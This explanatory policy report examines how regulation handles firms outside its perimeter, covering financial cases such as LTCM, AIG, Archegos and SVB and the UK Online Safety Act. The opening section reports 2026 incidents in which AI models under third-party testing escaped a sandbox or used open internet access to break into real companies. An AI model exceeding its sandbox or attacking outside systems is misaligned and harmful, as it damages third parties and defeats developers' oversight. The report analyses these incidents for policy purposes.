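Irregular is an Israeli start-up that tests models' hacking abilities for large AI companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organisations. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that Irregular ran the tests in all three cases.

| Developer | What happened | Explanation |
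|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face and a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs | The models escaped a restricted test environment |
| Anthropic | Models broke into three companies, with the earliest cases in April | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular left the models with internet access |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside service | Irregular wrongly configured the test and left internet access open |

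Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to review more than 141,000 test runs (Global News, *Anthropic AI models hack multiple organizations during research testing*). Neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed the break-ins before that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic notified Irregular and the companies on Monday 27 July and published its account that Thursday.

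In Meta's case, the model had instructions to hack a fictitious company, but a real company's website used the same name, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. The model had internet access and attacked the real company. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

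Irregular denied that the problem was a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and said there were no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was developing new standards for safe testing. Its denial fits the accounts from Anthropic and Meta, in which the models already had internet access. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a breakout from a sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain a test.

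#### Which duties applied?

Irregular had none of the special duties that frontier AI laws place on developers. It had not trained the models, so it was neither a frontier developer under California law nor, on the reported facts, a provider under EU law. In the tests, it was an operator of some of the most capable models in the world.

The developers had more duties, but these did not clearly require them to report the break-ins. SB 53 treats an event as a critical safety incident if, for example, a catastrophic risk materialises or a loss of control over a frontier model kills or injures someone. The reported break-ins do not appear to fit either description. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's case comes closest to this,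 but whether it qualifies would depend on how the models escaped and what risk that revealed.

In the EU, any duty to report a serious incident would fall on the model's provider, not its testing contractor. Whether the duty applied would depend on whether the model was already on the market and whether the break-in had caused serious enough harm. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside testing is immature, that its methods may at first be inconsistent, and that the AI Office may set out a common approach if necessary.

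Other laws still apply to a contractor. A company whose systems a model has entered could sue for negligence, and a developer could claim damages if Irregular broke their contract. Criminal law is less likely to apply, since the main American computer-crime statute generally requires intentional access. These laws deal mostly with harm after it has happened, and do not require a testing company to show in advance that its test environment is secure.

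Large developers can fill some of this gap through contracts. They can require isolated networks, monitor the tests and stop sending models to a company that fails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have the money and bargaining power to insist on this, and the publicity gives them a reason to. But months passed before Anthropic noticed the first break-in, so it cannot have been supervising the tests closely. The Next Web also calls the shared contractor a single point of failure, because one company's mistakes affected several developers.

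Contracts offer less protection when an operator downloads an open-weight model, because the developer may not know that the operator exists. If a small security company had run the same kind of test with such a model, no frontier developer would have supervised it, reviewed the records or told the victims.

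## What happened when risky financial firms fell outside banking rules?

Several of these firms ran up losses that regulated banks or the government had to deal with. In 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with fewer than 200 staff, came close to freezing parts of the world's bond markets. Ten years later, the US government committed $182 billion to the insurance group AIG after a unit of about 400 people made promises the group could not pay for. Neither firm had to hold capital against its bets as a bank would.

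Regulating more firms would not have prevented every case. Money-market funds already had a regulator, and bank examiners had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed in 2023.

### The boundary problem

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that any rule strong enough to matter penalises the firms inside the perimeter, so business moves to firms just outside it. These are often non-banks, which lend, borrow or take leveraged positions without a bank's licence and supervision. (Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than a firm's own capital could buy.)

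A simplified example shows why business moves:

return on capital = m ÷ k

Suppose a bank and a non-bank each make a yearly profit of $1 on $100 of loans. The bank must hold $8 of capital against those loans, so it earns 12.5% on its capital. The non-bank holds only $2, so it earns 50%. But if $3 of the loans go bad, the bank still has $5 of capital and the non-bank is bankrupt.

Investors can therefore earn more outside the perimeter as long as nothing goes wrong. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, which Goodhart wrote with four other economists in 2009, describes how frightened lenders move their money from unprotected firms to protected ones when something does go wrong. The unprotected firms then have to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and causes more losses. Banks are often exposed too, because they set up some of the outside firms themselves. Before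 2008, many banks had moved mortgage investments into legally separate companies, and then felt obliged to rescue those companies.

There is some evidence that business moves to firms outside banking rules, though not always. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek found in 2014 that when British regulators raised banks' capital requirements, foreign branches outside those requirements increased their lending, offsetting about a third of the intended reduction in lending. Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022), in *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, found that unregulated institutions played a growing part in the American credit boom before 2008, but that the regulated part of the system grew faster in the boom of the mid-1980s. The researchers do not claim to know what drives these shifts.

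Movement across the boundary can also be harmless. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office development, British regulators were relieved that their own banks had not. Such movement is more worrying when the outside firms' losses come back across the boundary. In the early 1970s, British "fringe banks", which were outside the controls on ordinary banks, financed much of the country's property boom. When the property market collapsed in 1973, the Bank of England organised a rescue of the better fringe banks, and Parliament extended the rules to all banks in 1979.

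### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

American securities law exempted hedge funds from most requirements if they did not advertise publicly and accepted only a small number of investors or only wealthy ones. Exempt funds did not have to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and no rule limited their borrowing, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), based in Connecticut, was one of these funds.

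Regulators relied on lenders to restrain the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). Days before officials visited LTCM to discuss its problems, the chairman of the Federal Reserve told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the lenders had been lax. LTCM's partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and banks competed for its business and accepted accounts that revealed little about its risks.

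The fund's leverage is its assets divided by its capital. At the end of August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets. Compared with the $4.8 billion of capital it had in January, that is a ratio of 26 to 1. But losses had by then reduced the capital to $2.3 billion:

125 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 54

At 54 to 1, a fall of less than 2% in the value of the assets would have wiped out the fund.

The fund had already lost about 15% of its capital by the end of July. It lost far more in August, when Russia stopped paying some of its debts and investors everywhere sold risky assets. LTCM had spread its money across many countries, but it was making much the same bet in each, that gaps between certain prices would narrow. Instead, the gaps widened almost everywhere at once. The fund's positions were too large to sell quickly, and it had about 75 trading partners. If it had defaulted, they would all have rushed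 to sell or replace the same investments, and the Federal Reserve feared that some markets would stop working.

LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose a combined $3 billion to $5 billion. GAO reports that this was not enough to bankrupt any of the major ones, so the main danger was the rush to sell. In September, 14 financial firms put $3.6 billion into the fund in return for a 90% stake. The original owners lost most of their money. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but contributed no public funds.

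Officials had missed the danger partly because they looked at banks and brokers one at a time. LTCM had pledged collateral for most of what it owed, so it was not among any lender's largest net exposures. One regulator had the fund's 1997 accounts, which showed its leverage and large derivatives positions, but found nothing worrying in them.

Leverage on this scale was not unusual. Goldman Sachs had a leverage ratio of 34 to 1, though the working group noted that large securities firms also had steadier sources of income. Much of their business was also outside the rules. At four large securities firms, the share of assets held outside the registered brokerage rose from 22% in 1994 to 41% in 1998, and the SEC had little power over the companies that held those assets.

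### AIG's derivatives unit, 2008

AIG Financial Products, a unit of the insurance group AIG, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays regular fees and the seller pays out if a debt goes bad. Swaps work much like insurance, whose sellers must keep reserves to pay claims, but the law did not treat them as insurance. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reports that the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed a deregulation that barred state insurance regulators from overseeing the swaps. Congress completed this deregulation in 2000. AIG had started selling swaps on bundles of mortgage debt in 1998, according to the bailout inspector general's *AIG Remains in TARP Mini Book*, so the gap already existed when the new law prevented the states from closing it.

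AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, because it owned a savings bank. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets in 2010 (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2010), while the whole group had about $1 trillion before the crisis. An agency that specialised in savings banks was therefore responsible for one of the world's largest insurers and its derivatives business. In its 2011 report, the commission criticised AIG for choosing a weak regulator. The agency had testified in 2010 that the derivatives unit was operating long before the agency became AIG's supervisor.

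The AIG unit sold swaps on more than $500 billion of assets. AIG reported that, at the end of 2007, $379 billion of this was for institutions, mainly in Europe, that wanted to reduce the capital they had to hold. These banks were subject to banking rules and used swaps from a company outside those rules to meet them.

The worst losses came from a smaller group of swaps, on $78 billion of bundled debts that included many risky mortgages. As house prices fell, buyers demanded collateral. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, some contracts also required more collateral if rating agencies downgraded AIG. The demands weakened AIG's finances and made a downgrade more likely, which would lead to further demands. By September 2008, AIG was running out of cash.

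On 16 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and total government commitments later reached $182 billion. The government took a stake of nearly 80%, at the expense of existing shareholders. In 2010, the U.S. Congress's oversight panel criticised officials for paying the unit's trading partners in full without demanding discounts, and cited an official estimate that taxpayers would lose $36 billion. The Treasury reported in December 2012 that the government had recovered everything, with a gain of $22.7 billion, but taxpayers had carried a large risk that AIG's trading partners had agreed to take.

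How far the gap in the rules caused this is open to dispute. The commission argued that insurance rules would have forced AIG to hold reserves and stopped it from promising collateral. Peter Wallison, a dissenting Republican member, wrote that the inquiry had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the financial crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). His objection concerns the crisis as a whole and is weaker for AIG itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Ongoing Government Assistance for American International Group (AIG)* attributes AIG's losses largely to its derivatives unit and a securities-lending programme at its insurance companies. State regulators supervised those insurers, so a large part of the damage came from regulated businesses.

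### Money-market funds, 2008 and 2020

Money-market funds grew because of a banking rule. From the 1930s, the US limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. The first money-market fund opened in 1971 and offered savers higher interest by investing their money in short-term debt. Investors could usually withdraw at a fixed price of $1 a share, so a fund felt like a bank account. The SEC regulated the funds as investments and limited what they could buy, but the funds did not have to hold capital as banks did, and the government did not insure investors' money.

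In September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman Brothers debt, little more than 1% of its assets of about $62 billion. When Lehman went bankrupt, the fund could no longer pay $1 a share, and investors in other money market funds feared that theirs would fall short too. The SEC later reported that investors withdrew about $300 billion from funds holding company debt in one week, or 14% of those funds' assets. The funds had been lending to banks and other businesses, which suddenly struggled to borrow.

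The Treasury responded by guaranteeing existing investments in participating funds, and the Federal Reserve lent money so that banks could buy the funds' assets. The guarantee cost taxpayers nothing and earned $1.2 billion in fees. Reserve Primary's investors eventually got back about 99 cents on the dollar, although many waited a long time for some of it. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* uses money-market funds as its example of why governments cannot simply let firms outside banking rules fail. Once enough voters have savings in such firms, they will demand protection and get it.

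Investors rushed to withdraw again in March 2020, when the pandemic made companies and investors need cash quickly. A government working group found that they withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of total assets, in two weeks from company-debt funds that were used by institutions and open to the public. A reform made after 2008 may have contributed. It let funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals if their most easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, which gave investors a reason to leave before a fund reached that point. The Federal Reserve again lent against the funds' assets, with $10 billion of Treasury money to cover possible losses, and investors got their money back.

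### Archegos, 2021

Investment advisers in the US generally have to register with the SEC, but one that manages only one family's money is exempt because it has no outside investors to protect. Bill Hwang's hedge fund pleaded guilty to fraud in 2012, after which he closed it to outsiders and turned it into a family office, Archegos Capital Management.

Archegos made its biggest bets through total return swaps. In these contracts a bank buys shares and passes the gains or losses to its client, who pays a fee and puts up part of the money. The banks legally owned the shares, so Archegos did not appear in the public filings that large shareholders make. Several banks sold it swaps on the same few companies, and none of them could see what the others had sold.

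According to the SEC, Archegos had about $1.5 billion of capital and $10 billion of positions in March 2020. A year later it had more than $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of positions. Its leverage had fallen from nearly 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1, far below LTCM's, but it was vulnerable because it had put so much money into so few companies. When the share prices of some of those companies fell in March 2021, its banks demanded cash that Archegos did not have, and then competed to sell the shares.

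The banks lost more than $10 billion in total. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on Archegos, which had paid it less than $20 million the previous year. Credit Suisse's shareholders bore that loss, and the scandal damaged the bank, which collapsed two years later for several reasons. The government didn't rescue Archegos or reimburse its lenders. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024, partly because his firm had lied to banks about its positions.

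Registration might not have prevented Archegos's collapse. Large hedge funds at the time reported to the SEC within 60 days of the end of each quarter, and Archegos grew very quickly during the winter before it failed. A report for the end of 2020 could have given regulators a few weeks' warning if it had been truthful and they had read it promptly.

### Silicon Valley Bank, below the strictest line

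Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, was a supervised bank, so its case concerns how strict the rules were for a bank of its size. After the 2008 crisis, Congress required tougher standards for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. SVB's chief executive told a Senate committee in 2015 that banks like his did not present systemic risks. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve choose which standards to apply to banks above $100 billion.

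Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced a loss on bonds it had sold, and customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The government promised to protect all depositors, including those above the usual insurance limit, but not SVB's shareholders. The deposit insurance agency first estimated the cost at $20 billion, and it charged other banks for the part spent protecting uninsured deposits.

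The Federal Reserve's review, published that April under its vice-chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first, then criticised supervisors for missing some problems and acting slowly on others. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also blamed the changes that followed the 2018 law for lowering standards and encouraging less assertive supervision. It estimated that under the earlier rules, SVB's easily sold assets would have fallen short of the requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023.

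Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that one member had prepared the review in a short time. She blamed poor supervision more than the changes to the rules. Some facts support her. SVB's largest unrealised losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds it said it would hold to maturity, and the earlier capital rules would have ignored those losses too. The Federal Reserve's main stress test at the time also assumed falling interest rates, so it would not have tested the risk that brought SVB down. But the liquidity estimate is hard to dismiss, since a bank facing a run needs assets it can sell. The higher threshold probably made the failure more likely without being its main cause.

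### What do firms do just below a threshold?

Some firms stay small on purpose. New York Community Bancorp spent several years just under a regulatory threshold of $50 billion in assets, and sold loans to stay there, until Congress raised the threshold. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found in 2018 that banks slightly below the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds grew more slowly after Congress introduced those thresholds. Alvero, Ando and Xiao used the crowding of banks below such thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. They found that the costs were substantial but much lower than the banks' own estimates.

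The best-known evidence outside finance comes from France, where many labour laws, such as the duty to set up a works council, apply to companies with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms with 49 employees and unusually few with slightly more. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. However, some of these firms may only have looked small, because a threshold can lead companies to report a different number without changing what they do. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, at the French statistics office, found in 2010 that the pattern was much weaker in payroll records than in the figures companies gave on their tax returns.

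The date of measurement matters too. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* describes banks making their balance sheets look safer at the end of the year, and suggests using an average of monthly or weekly figures instead of year-end ones.

Nobody has published comparable evidence for AI developers. The laws are new, and only about 30 public AI models had passed 10^25 operations by April 2025, whereas researchers detected the patterns in France by comparing large numbers of companies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at an estimated 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, resembles a bank with $49 billion in assets. But the estimate could easily be wrong by more than 3%, and DeepSeek might have limited the model's training compute because of its budget or a shortage of chips.

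Splitting a company is another way to stay below a threshold. SB 53 makes this difficult by counting commonly controlled companies together, but that rule would not cover a spin-off with independent owners, even if it depended on its former parent for money and computers. The rule also applies only to revenue. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that one person or company has used, so a group might argue that if two subsidiaries each did part of the training, their compute should not be added together. Courts could reject this as a sham, but none has yet had to decide.

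### How large is the non-bank sector now?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from major economies, reported in December 2025 that non-bank financial assets totaled $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024. This was 51% of all financial assets in the countries it covers, and had grown about twice as fast as banks' assets that year. The total includes the assets of insurers and pension funds, which have their own regulators, and the FSB classes less than a third of it as carrying bank-like risks. The FSB's *Guardrails for growth* (2025), a speech on securities regulation, calls the growth of asset management perhaps the most significant market development since the 1990s.

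Regulation can expand even as non-bank finance grows. Arseneau and colleagues found that the share of American financial assets held by institutions with some form of safety regulation rose from about 65% in the early 1980s to about 75% in 2020. But the Federal Reserve's main tools for making the system safer, its stress tests and adjustable capital requirements for banks, covered only about a third of those regulated assets. The study leaves out hedge funds and private equity firms because its data do not list them separately, so it would have missed a fund like LTCM.

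In *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Gustavo Pessoa argues that reforms after 2008 made banks safer but moved some risks to places that bank supervisors see less clearly. He explains that a run on a non-bank is hard to recognise while it is happening because nobody queues outside a branch. Lenders decline to renew loans or ask for more collateral, and the borrower has to sell whatever it can.

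Two companies that failed in September 2025 showed how little some lenders knew about their borrowers. Tricolor sold used cars on credit, mostly to people with poor or no credit history. Prosecutors allege that it pledged the same car loans to more than one lender, and that by August it had promised about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion. JPMorgan lost about $170 million. First Brands made car parts and owed more than $10 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. It borrowed partly from finance companies and funds that lent against its unpaid invoices, and some of them suspected it had used the same invoices twice. Prosecutors have since charged the founders of both companies with fraud.

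First Brands was a manufacturer that borrowed from non-banks, so stricter rules for financial firms would have affected it only through its lenders. The losses were far smaller than in 2008, and the financial system absorbed them. As in the Archegos case, each lender knew what it was owed but not what the borrower had promised to others.

### Why did the rules miss these firms?

The cases have three main causes, and only one of them concerns where a size threshold was set:

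| Main cause | Cases | Would a lower size threshold have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal category | AIG's derivatives unit, money-market funds | No. Size did not exempt them; the law classed their products as something other than insurance or deposits |
| Size threshold too high | Silicon Valley Bank | Probably somewhat |
| Exposure nobody could see | LTCM, Archegos, Tricolor, First Brands | Only if someone had added up each firm's borrowing from all its lenders |

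Some cases belong in more than one row. LTCM and Archegos also benefited from legal exemptions, and AIG's swaps were hard for outsiders to value. But a regulator already had LTCM's accounts and did not see the danger in them, so removing the exemptions would have done little unless officials had also collected the right information and understood it.

Several of these firms were small by the usual measures. LTCM employed "not quite two hundred people", according to Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund. *AIG's Cassano* (Credit Writedowns, 2010) reports that AIG's derivatives unit had about 400 employees, in a group with more than 100,000. Archegos had roughly 50, or about $3 billion of positions per employee. A rule that exempted small employers would have left out Archegos. A revenue test could also have excluded it, because a family office, like an AI lab with no products, has no customers.

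## How did finance and online-safety regulators deal with the firms left out?

Finance regulators have tried four remedies, and none has a strong record. They have put named firms under supervision, set rules for an activity regardless of who carries it out, worked through the banks that lend to a firm, and made firms report their positions. For websites, the UK's Online Safety Act instead gives every service in scope some basic duties and adds more for the largest, so the regulator can act against a small site that does serious harm. The regulator has done so, but by October 2026 it had collected less than 2% of the fines it had imposed.

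### Putting named firms under supervision

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010, two years after AIG's rescue. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the main federal financial regulators. The law lets it designate a non-bank of any size for Federal Reserve supervision, under stricter standards, if the company's activities or financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability.

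The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, General Electric's lending arm, and the insurers Prudential and MetLife. None still has that status, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation. She found that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress and had ignored what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal after the administration changed. The council released the other three companies between 2016 and 2018.

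General Electric's case is the best evidence that designation can reduce risk. The company sold most of its lending business, and the council then agreed that what remained was no longer a threat. Investors had wanted the company to concentrate on manufacturing, but losing the extra supervision was also one reason it sold.

Since then the council has changed its guidance each time the presidency has passed to the other party:

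| Guidance | Where the council looks first | Must benefits justify the costs? | Companies designated under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual companies | Not stated | Four |
| 2019 | Activities across the market | Yes | None |
| 2023 | No fixed order | No | None |
| 2026 (proposed) | Activities across the market | Yes | Not yet in force |

Under the March 2026 proposal, the council would designate a company only if rules on the activity could not deal with the risk. It would have to estimate how likely the company was to fall into distress, and the possible harm would have to be "severe damage" to the wider economy. A company under review would get an "off-ramp", a period in which it or its regulators could fix the problem and avoid designation. The council expects such fixes to take no more than 180 days. It was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's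 *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of its next meeting, lists votes on the budget and minutes but none on the guidance.

The council has not used this power for more than a decade. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee the council, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that the committee had not met because no company had been selected for designation. Other committees continued to monitor risks, and the inspectors general found no failure to carry out the law. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

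Those years included the 2020 run on money-market funds and the collapse of Archegos. Designation would probably have been too slow for Archegos even if the council had noticed it. The firm's positions grew sixteenfold in about a year, and a 180-day off-ramp before the detailed review would have taken up half of that time. The council could not have designated First Brands, which made car parts, because the power covers only companies engaged mainly in finance.

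### Same activity, same regulation?

If a bank and a technology company both make home loans, it seems fair to hold both to the same lending rules. Regulators call this principle "same activity, same risk, same regulation". It would also make a size threshold unnecessary, since the rules would apply to any firm that makes home loans.

Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, argue that the slogan obscures a choice between activity-based and entity-based rules. They define an activity-based rule as one that constrains a single activity regardless of what else the firm does. Such a rule might cap home loans at 80% of the property's value. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities, as a bank's capital requirement does by comparing the loans the bank has made with how it has funded them.

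Two firms can make identical home loans, one with its shareholders' money and the other with money it borrows afresh every night. Only the second can suffer a run, but a rule on the loans alone would treat both the same. Borio and colleagues therefore recommend entity-based rules where the danger is that a whole firm fails, which in finance usually means that it has borrowed too much or promised to repay money faster than it can sell its assets. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had both problems, and no limit on any one of its trades would have revealed its total leverage. Borio and colleagues recommend activity-based rules where the activity itself can break down, as when a payment system stops working, and a regulator can constrain it separately.

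Loan caps and capital requirements can reinforce each other. A cap makes borrowers less likely to default, and a capital requirement helps the bank survive if they do. But Borio and colleagues note that in practice loan caps may apply only to banks, in which case the risky loans can move to other lenders.

Credit default swaps, the contracts that brought down AIG, were a good candidate for an activity rule. After 2008, Congress required many sellers of swaps to use clearing houses or put up collateral upfront, with exemptions for ordinary businesses hedging against price changes. This makes it harder for a firm like AIG to sell huge amounts of protection with nothing set aside. But the collateral rules also created a problem. Borio and colleagues report that in March 2020, demands for more collateral led each firm to protect its own cash, which could harm trading as a whole.

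They also reject the idea that identical rules are always fair. A payment company that handles half of a country's transactions can do far more damage by failing than one that handles 1%, so they would apply tighter standards to it even though both carry out the same activity. This is a reasoned defence of size thresholds, but it depends on harm growing with a firm's market share.

An activity-based approach also needs a regulator with power over everyone who carries out the activity. FSOC can only recommend that other agencies act, and they may decline. If no agency covers the activity, the council can do little more than ask Congress for a new law. No agency covered AIG's swaps before 2008.

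### Control through the lenders

After the hedge fund LTCM nearly collapsed in 1998, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets recommended that banks take more care in examining the hedge funds they lent to, and that bank supervisors check that they did. It did not recommend supervising the funds themselves as banks. Working through lenders takes little supervisory effort to reach firms that regulators don't supervise directly, because there are far fewer large banks than hedge funds and a bank can refuse to lend until it gets the information it wants.

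The collapse of Archegos in 2021 showed how little this achieved, because its banks again did not know the firm's total positions. Collateral mainly protects the bank that takes it. That bank has much less reason to care whether its client's collapse would hurt other banks, or whether a dozen of them would then try to sell the same shares.

Even careful lenders may lack the necessary information. Suppose a fund has $2 billion of capital, and each of five banks finances $8 billion of its positions. A bank that sees only its own business would calculate:

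8 ÷ 2 = 4

The fund's true leverage is:

(5 × 8) ÷ 2 = 20

With leverage of 4 to 1, the fund could survive a fall of almost 25% in its investments, but at 20 to 1 a fall of 5% would wipe it out. Each bank could stay within its own limits and still badly misjudge the danger.

### Making exposures visible

A reporting duty can supply the missing total without requiring anyone to supervise the fund. Since 2010, US law has required most large hedge-fund advisers to register and file regular reports on their funds' positions and borrowing. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has also required an adviser with a large fund to report within 72 hours if, for example, the fund loses a fifth of its value in ten business days.

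LTCM's heavy losses in August 1998 would probably have triggered such a report a few weeks before its rescue in September, though its smaller losses earlier that year probably would not have. A family office such as Archegos still does not have to file one, although the danger in 2021 was to Archegos's lenders.

Pessoa, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes that regulators map the connections between banks and non-banks, including loans, derivatives and collateral that several firms have reused. They would collect this information continuously, share it among agencies and test how banks would cope if their non-bank clients suddenly had to find cash. He does not want every fund regulated like a bank. His proposals address the error in the five-bank example, because a regulator with all five figures could add them up. But a regulator could still miss the danger, as the official who had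 LTCM's accounts in 1997 did.

### The UK's basic duties for every website

A small website can harm people directly, whereas a small hedge fund does most of its damage through the banks and markets around it. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and sites where users can see one another's posts. All of them must assess the risk of illegal content, take steps against it and let people report it. Those that children are likely to use must also protect children. These duties apply to a forum with a hundred members as well as to Facebook.

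Services that meet further thresholds join a public register and owe more. Kyle (2024), then the technology secretary, set the thresholds as follows:

| Category | Average monthly UK users | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | Recommends content to users |
| 1, alternative test | More than 7 million | Recommends content, and users can forward or share it |
| 2A (search) | More than 7 million | Is not limited to one topic or a selected set of sites |
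| 2B | More than 3 million | Users can send each other direct messages |

Category 1 services have the most extra duties. They must enforce their terms of service, protect journalism and act against fraudulent advertisements. They must also give adults tools to avoid material about suicide, self-harm and hatred, even when it is legal. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, estimated early on that 35 to 60 services would fall into one of the categories, according to the law firm Wiggin.

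The EU's Digital Services Act likewise reserves its heaviest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Smaller platforms have lighter duties, and the Commission cannot move one into the top tier even if it is unusually dangerous.

#### A change from "and" to "or"

The British bill originally required the Category 1 threshold to combine user numbers with a site's functions, such as live-streaming or anonymous posting. In July 2023 Baroness Morgan, a former culture secretary, persuaded the House of Lords to change "and" to "or". The government accepted the change that September and told peers that ministers could now set a threshold by user numbers, by functions or by both. Supporters expected the change to bring small sites that promoted suicide or racial hatred into Category 1.

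But another amendment to the bill had changed what ministers had to consider when setting the Category 1 threshold, replacing the risk of harm to adults with "how easily, quickly and widely" users' content spreads. Ofcom found that content spreads more widely on services with more users, and advised the government to keep a minimum number of users in every test. Kyle accepted the advice on 16 December 2024. He said that any threshold had to reflect the factors in the Act, rest on evidence and avoid unintended consequences, and that he wanted the duties in force quickly. In February 2025, a minister told a Commons committee that the thresholds were unlikely to capture "small but risky services" (Hansard, 2025).

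Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), the record of a Lords debate that month, shows that this angered the peers who had worked on the bill. Morgan argued that ministers had to consider how content spreads but could also consider other factors. Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, did not believe government lawyers were unable to draft a suitable test. Suicide-prevention, mental health and anti-hate charities had written to the prime minister to object. Lord Clement-Jones, who led the opposition in the debate, warned that people who spread harmful material would move to the sites with the fewest duties.

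Baroness Jones, the minister, replied that the government had looked for a workable condition but had not found one. It feared bringing in hundreds of small, harmless services. That concern has some merit. A suicide forum can have the same functions as a model-railway forum, so neither its functions nor its user numbers show that it is dangerous. A regulator could instead have named particular sites, perhaps using coroners' reports, but Jones said that the Act did not let ministers hand that decision to coroners or to Ofcom. Morgan's amendment gave ministers another kind of threshold, but they probably needed a power to designate individual sites.

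The user thresholds can also catch services that peers considered low-risk, such as Wikipedia, which has more than 7 million monthly users in the UK. If Wikipedia fell into Category 1, it might have to let verified users stop unverified ones from editing their work, although its accuracy depends on volunteers correcting each other. The foundation behind Wikipedia challenged the thresholds in court, but they remained in place. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that the case delayed Ofcom's register by about a year, to July 2026. Ofcom must also maintain an up-to-date list of services that are close to Category 1, though these services have no extra duties.

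### Did the basic duties work on small sites?

Dawes (2024), Ofcom's chief executive, had promised Kyle a special taskforce for small but risky services. She pointed out that even the basic duties become stricter as risk increases. Under the draft codes, even a little-used file-sharing site would have to scan for known images of child abuse, because offenders often use such sites. She also cited an earlier scheme for video-sharing platforms, under which every pornography site covered had introduced age checks. However, that scheme applied only to companies with a base in the UK, and most of the small sites that Ofcom pursues today are abroad.

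Its first investigation under the new Act, opened in April 2025, concerned an American suicide forum. LBC's *Ofcom will take no further legal action against suicide forum* reports that the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, links the forum to 164 deaths in the UK. The case went slowly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Ofcom opens its investigation |
| 1 July 2025 | The forum blocks visitors with UK internet addresses |
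| 4–6 November 2025 | Samaritans, a charity, shows Ofcom that a copy at another address is open to UK users |
| 13 May 2026 | Ofcom finds that registered UK members can still log in, and fines the provider £950,000 |
| 12 June 2026 | The deadline for payment passes with the fine unpaid |
| July 2026 | Ofcom ends legal action after the forum closes the gap for members |

Most people in the UK can no longer reach the forum, but a determined or desperate person still can by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. The drop in access is a real gain, but it took more than a year. Ofcom could not ask a court to make internet providers block the site, because the Act allows such orders only while a service is breaking its duties. The provider had disputed that UK law applied to it.

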